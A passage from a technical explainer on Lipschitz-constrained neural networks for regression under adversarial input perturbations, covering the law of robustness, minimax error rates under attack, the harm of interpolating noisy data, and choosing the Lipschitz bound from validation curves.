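Adding rows makes this worse because the rows then lie closer together. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found a regime in which the Lipschitz constant of a perfect fit must grow like n^(1/d), where n is the number of rows and d the number of inputs. n^(1/d) is about 9 for the power plant data, which has 7,650 rows and 4 inputs, and about 3 for the 2.2 million flights with 14 inputs. These figures show only how the constant scales, not its value.

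When there are many inputs, rows are far apart and the number of parameters matters more. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models with p parameters whose mean squared error on the training data is below the noise variance σ² by at least η. Such a model must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

(η/σ) · √(nd/p)

if the inputs are scaled so that a typical row has length 1. With standardised inputs, a typical row has length √d, so the limit becomes (η/σ)·√(n/p). Both versions omit constants and logarithmic factors.

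The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a function with a limited slope stays close to its average at almost all inputs. Normal distributions in many dimensions have this property. Suppose the training values are +1 or −1 at random. A function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs, so it can't be close to both +1 and −1. The chance that it fits all n rows is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, and it is very unlikely that any of them fits all the rows unless L² is at least about nd/p.

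In general, n parameters are enough to fit n values, but a fit with a moderate Lipschitz constant needs about n·d, where d is the input dimension. Bubeck and Sellke show that this requirement is nearly tight by constructing such a fit with n(d + 1) parameters, using a sum of smooth bumps centred on the training points.

For the four networks attacked by Gupta and colleagues, the comparison looks like this:

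| Dataset | Parameters | Training rows × inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 123 | 31,000 |
| Red wine | 22,400 | 14,000 |
| Abalone | 200,000 | 27,000 |
| Flights | about 10,000 | 31 million |

The wine and abalone networks may be large enough to fit the noise without very steep slopes, while the other two are far too small. This is only a rough guide, because the law omits constants and is most informative when there are many inputs.

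The law concerns training errors below the noise level, and a model can predict new values well without fitting its training data that closely. The law therefore doesn't show that a small network with a low L must predict badly. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the steep slopes. A cap can likewise stop a network from memorising noise. A higher training error under a cap is therefore not evidence that the network predicts new values less accurately, and the designer should look at the error on held-out data.

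Later papers relaxed some of the assumptions. The original law requires weights of moderate size, and Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with very large weights that violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves the law for two-layer ReLU networks without this condition, up to a logarithmic factor. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and data whose rows depend on one another, such as successive hourly measurements. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that classifiers also need about n·d parameters to combine a low training error with stable, confident predictions.

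### The attacked error that no model can avoid

Some error under attack would remain even if the model's designer knew the true function. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, calculated how much must remain in the worst case over all inputs. The original input could be anywhere within a distance ε of the perturbed one, so the safest prediction is halfway between the highest and lowest true values in that region. The unavoidable error is half the difference between those two values, at the input where that difference is largest.

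If the true function has Lipschitz constant L*, the unavoidable error is at most L*·ε. For a flight model with L* = 20 minutes per unit of input and ε = 0.1, that is 2 minutes. If the set of possible inputs is convex, the halfway function's constant is also at most L*, because moving the region by some distance changes the true function's highest and lowest values in it by at most L* times that distance. Setting L = L* therefore allows both the true function, which is best on clean data, and the halfway function, which is best under attack.

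When the true function is a straight line, the halfway function is the same line, except near the edges of the data. Flattening the model then does not help under this worst-case measure. Some flattening helped in the ridge example because squared errors were averaged over inputs that mostly lie near the centre, where a flatter model loses little accuracy.

The earlier delivery-fee example is different because the fee jumps from 0 to 10 euros at 5 kilograms. If an attacker can falsify the weight by even a gram, any model can be wrong by 5 euros near the threshold. Limiting the model's slope to 1 euro per kilogram does not increase that unavoidable error, but it spreads errors on clean data over a much wider range of weights. A model that rises at this rate from 0 to 10 euros gives the wrong fee for most parcels up to 10 kilograms.

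Peng and Yang proved that when the true function has to be learned from data, the lowest worst-case error any method can guarantee is of the same order as the sum of the error the best method would have without an attack and the unavoidable error just described. This result is for the hardest function in a given class, so the error may be lower for a particular function.

Their later paper, *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, gives an explicit rate for average squared error. For true functions with a bounded slope, it is

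n^(−2/(2+d)) + ε²

with inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal when ε = n^(−1/(2+d)). For 10,000 rows and 4 inputs, this is about 0.2. Below that size, an attack leaves the order of the error unchanged, though it can still increase the error by a constant factor. Above it, the extra smoothing mentioned earlier means averaging over neighbourhoods about as wide as the attack. Applied to Lipschitz caps, which the paper does not analyse, the same reasoning suggests tightening a cap beyond its best clean setting only when the attack is large compared with the errors that limited data already cause.

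### Close fits that fail under attack

A model can predict clean data well and still contain narrow spikes that an attacker can reach. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied models that pass through, or close to, every noisy training value. Earlier work had shown that such models can reach the best possible convergence rate on clean data. Peng and Yang proved that these models cannot reach the best possible rate under attack unless the attack is extremely small.

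One simulation used 80 inputs drawn between −2 and 2, with noise of variance 0.5 added to the curve x³ − x. The attacker could move each test input by up to 0.05. The table shows the median squared error against the true curve over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Fit to the noisy training values | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smooth | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, with adjusted points | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
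| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Smallest-weight ReLU network | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The second method changes the smooth curve only at the training inputs, moving its values there to within 0.3 of the noisy data. Test inputs almost never coincide with those points, so the clean error stays the same. An attacker can move an input onto one of them, which triples the attacked error. The singular-kernel method gives extreme weight to the nearest training values. Its clean error is only slightly higher than the smooth method's, but its attacked error is five times as high. The ReLU network's attacked error is very uncertain, with a standard error of 2.155.

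More data can make a close fit worse, an effect Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size." With n training points in d dimensions, an attack of size ε can reach, on average, a number of points proportional to n·ε^d. When this number is small, a close fit adds squared error in proportion to it. Once the attacker can reach about one point, the error stops shrinking as data accumulate. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of reachable points, because the attacker can choose the one with the largest noise.

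A Lipschitz cap excludes these spikes. If two training rows are a distance D apart and their values differ by more than L·D, no model with constant L can fit both. The cap may raise training error substantially but barely change clean error on new data. Peng and Yang did not test capped networks, so the size of the benefit in practice is unknown. Their result also depends on noise in the training values. If the values are exact and the true function is smooth, a close fit need not contain spikes.

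### Choosing L from validation curves

A designer rarely knows the true function's Lipschitz constant, or how far below it to set the bound for a given amount of data. Pairs of training rows give a first estimate of the constant through G/D, the difference in their targets divided by the distance between their inputs. Noise inflates this ratio for close pairs, so distant pairs are more reliable. The designer should then use held-out data to choose the bound.

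1. Standardise the inputs, and take the budget ε and its norm from the attack that the application has to withstand.
2. Train networks with a range of targets, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, along with an uncapped network. Repeat each with several random starting points.
3. Measure the clean error and the attacked error of every network on validation data, using an iterated attack with several restarts.
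4. Plot both errors against L, and find the lowest point of each curve.

If the curves behave as they do in the linear example, the useful range lies between the two lowest points. Outside that range, another setting lowers both the clean error and the attacked error. Within it, the designer has to decide how much accuracy on clean data to give up for accuracy under attack.

*Neural-ESO* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a control system that combines a neural network with a mechanism for correcting the network's errors. It tested the system under changed operating conditions instead of attacks. The table gives the average tracking error in centimetres.

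| Lipschitz constant | Usual conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 | 2.59 |

A constant of 1.0 was best under the usual conditions and 0.5 under the changed ones. Both 0.2 and 2.0 were worse than 0.5 under both sets of conditions. The researchers chose 1.0 because they prioritised precision under the usual conditions. A designer more worried about unfamiliar conditions would choose 0.5, which is 0.34 centimetres less accurate under the usual conditions but 0.90 centimetres more accurate under the changed ones. The four settings are too far apart to locate the best values precisely.

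When the budget is uncertain, the designer can plot an attacked-error curve for each plausible value. If one model has the lowest error at every budget, it is the obvious choice, and Yin and Lesage-Landry looked for such a model. Often there won't be one, because the best L in the linear example falls as the budget grows.

Lébé and colleagues traced a similar trade-off for their object detector by varying τ, which multiplies the class scores in the training loss. A lower τ gave more robustness and less accuracy on clean images. A model that only predicts numbers has no class scores to multiply, so the designer has to vary L directly.

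A weak attack can lead to the wrong choice. If it misses the worst perturbations of the steeper networks, their attacked errors look too low and the designer picks too large an L. A second curve guards against this. For each validation row, add the largest shift that the network's bound allows to its clean error, then average the squares:

average of (|f(x) − y| + L·ε)²

Here L should be the tightest bound available for the finished network, such as the semidefinite one. The true error under attack lies between this curve and the one measured with the attack. In the linear model, the two curves coincide. If both curves are lowest at about the same target in a deeper network, the choice of target doesn't depend much on the strength of the attack. If their minima are far apart, the designer needs a stronger attack or a tighter bound before relying on either curve.

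Some applications also limit how far an attack may move the output. If that limit is t, the network's proven Lipschitz constant must be at most t/ε, even if a larger value does better in validation. If the clean error at that constant is too high, the designer can switch to an architecture that uses more of the allowed slope, or protect some inputs from tampering so that a smaller ε is realistic.
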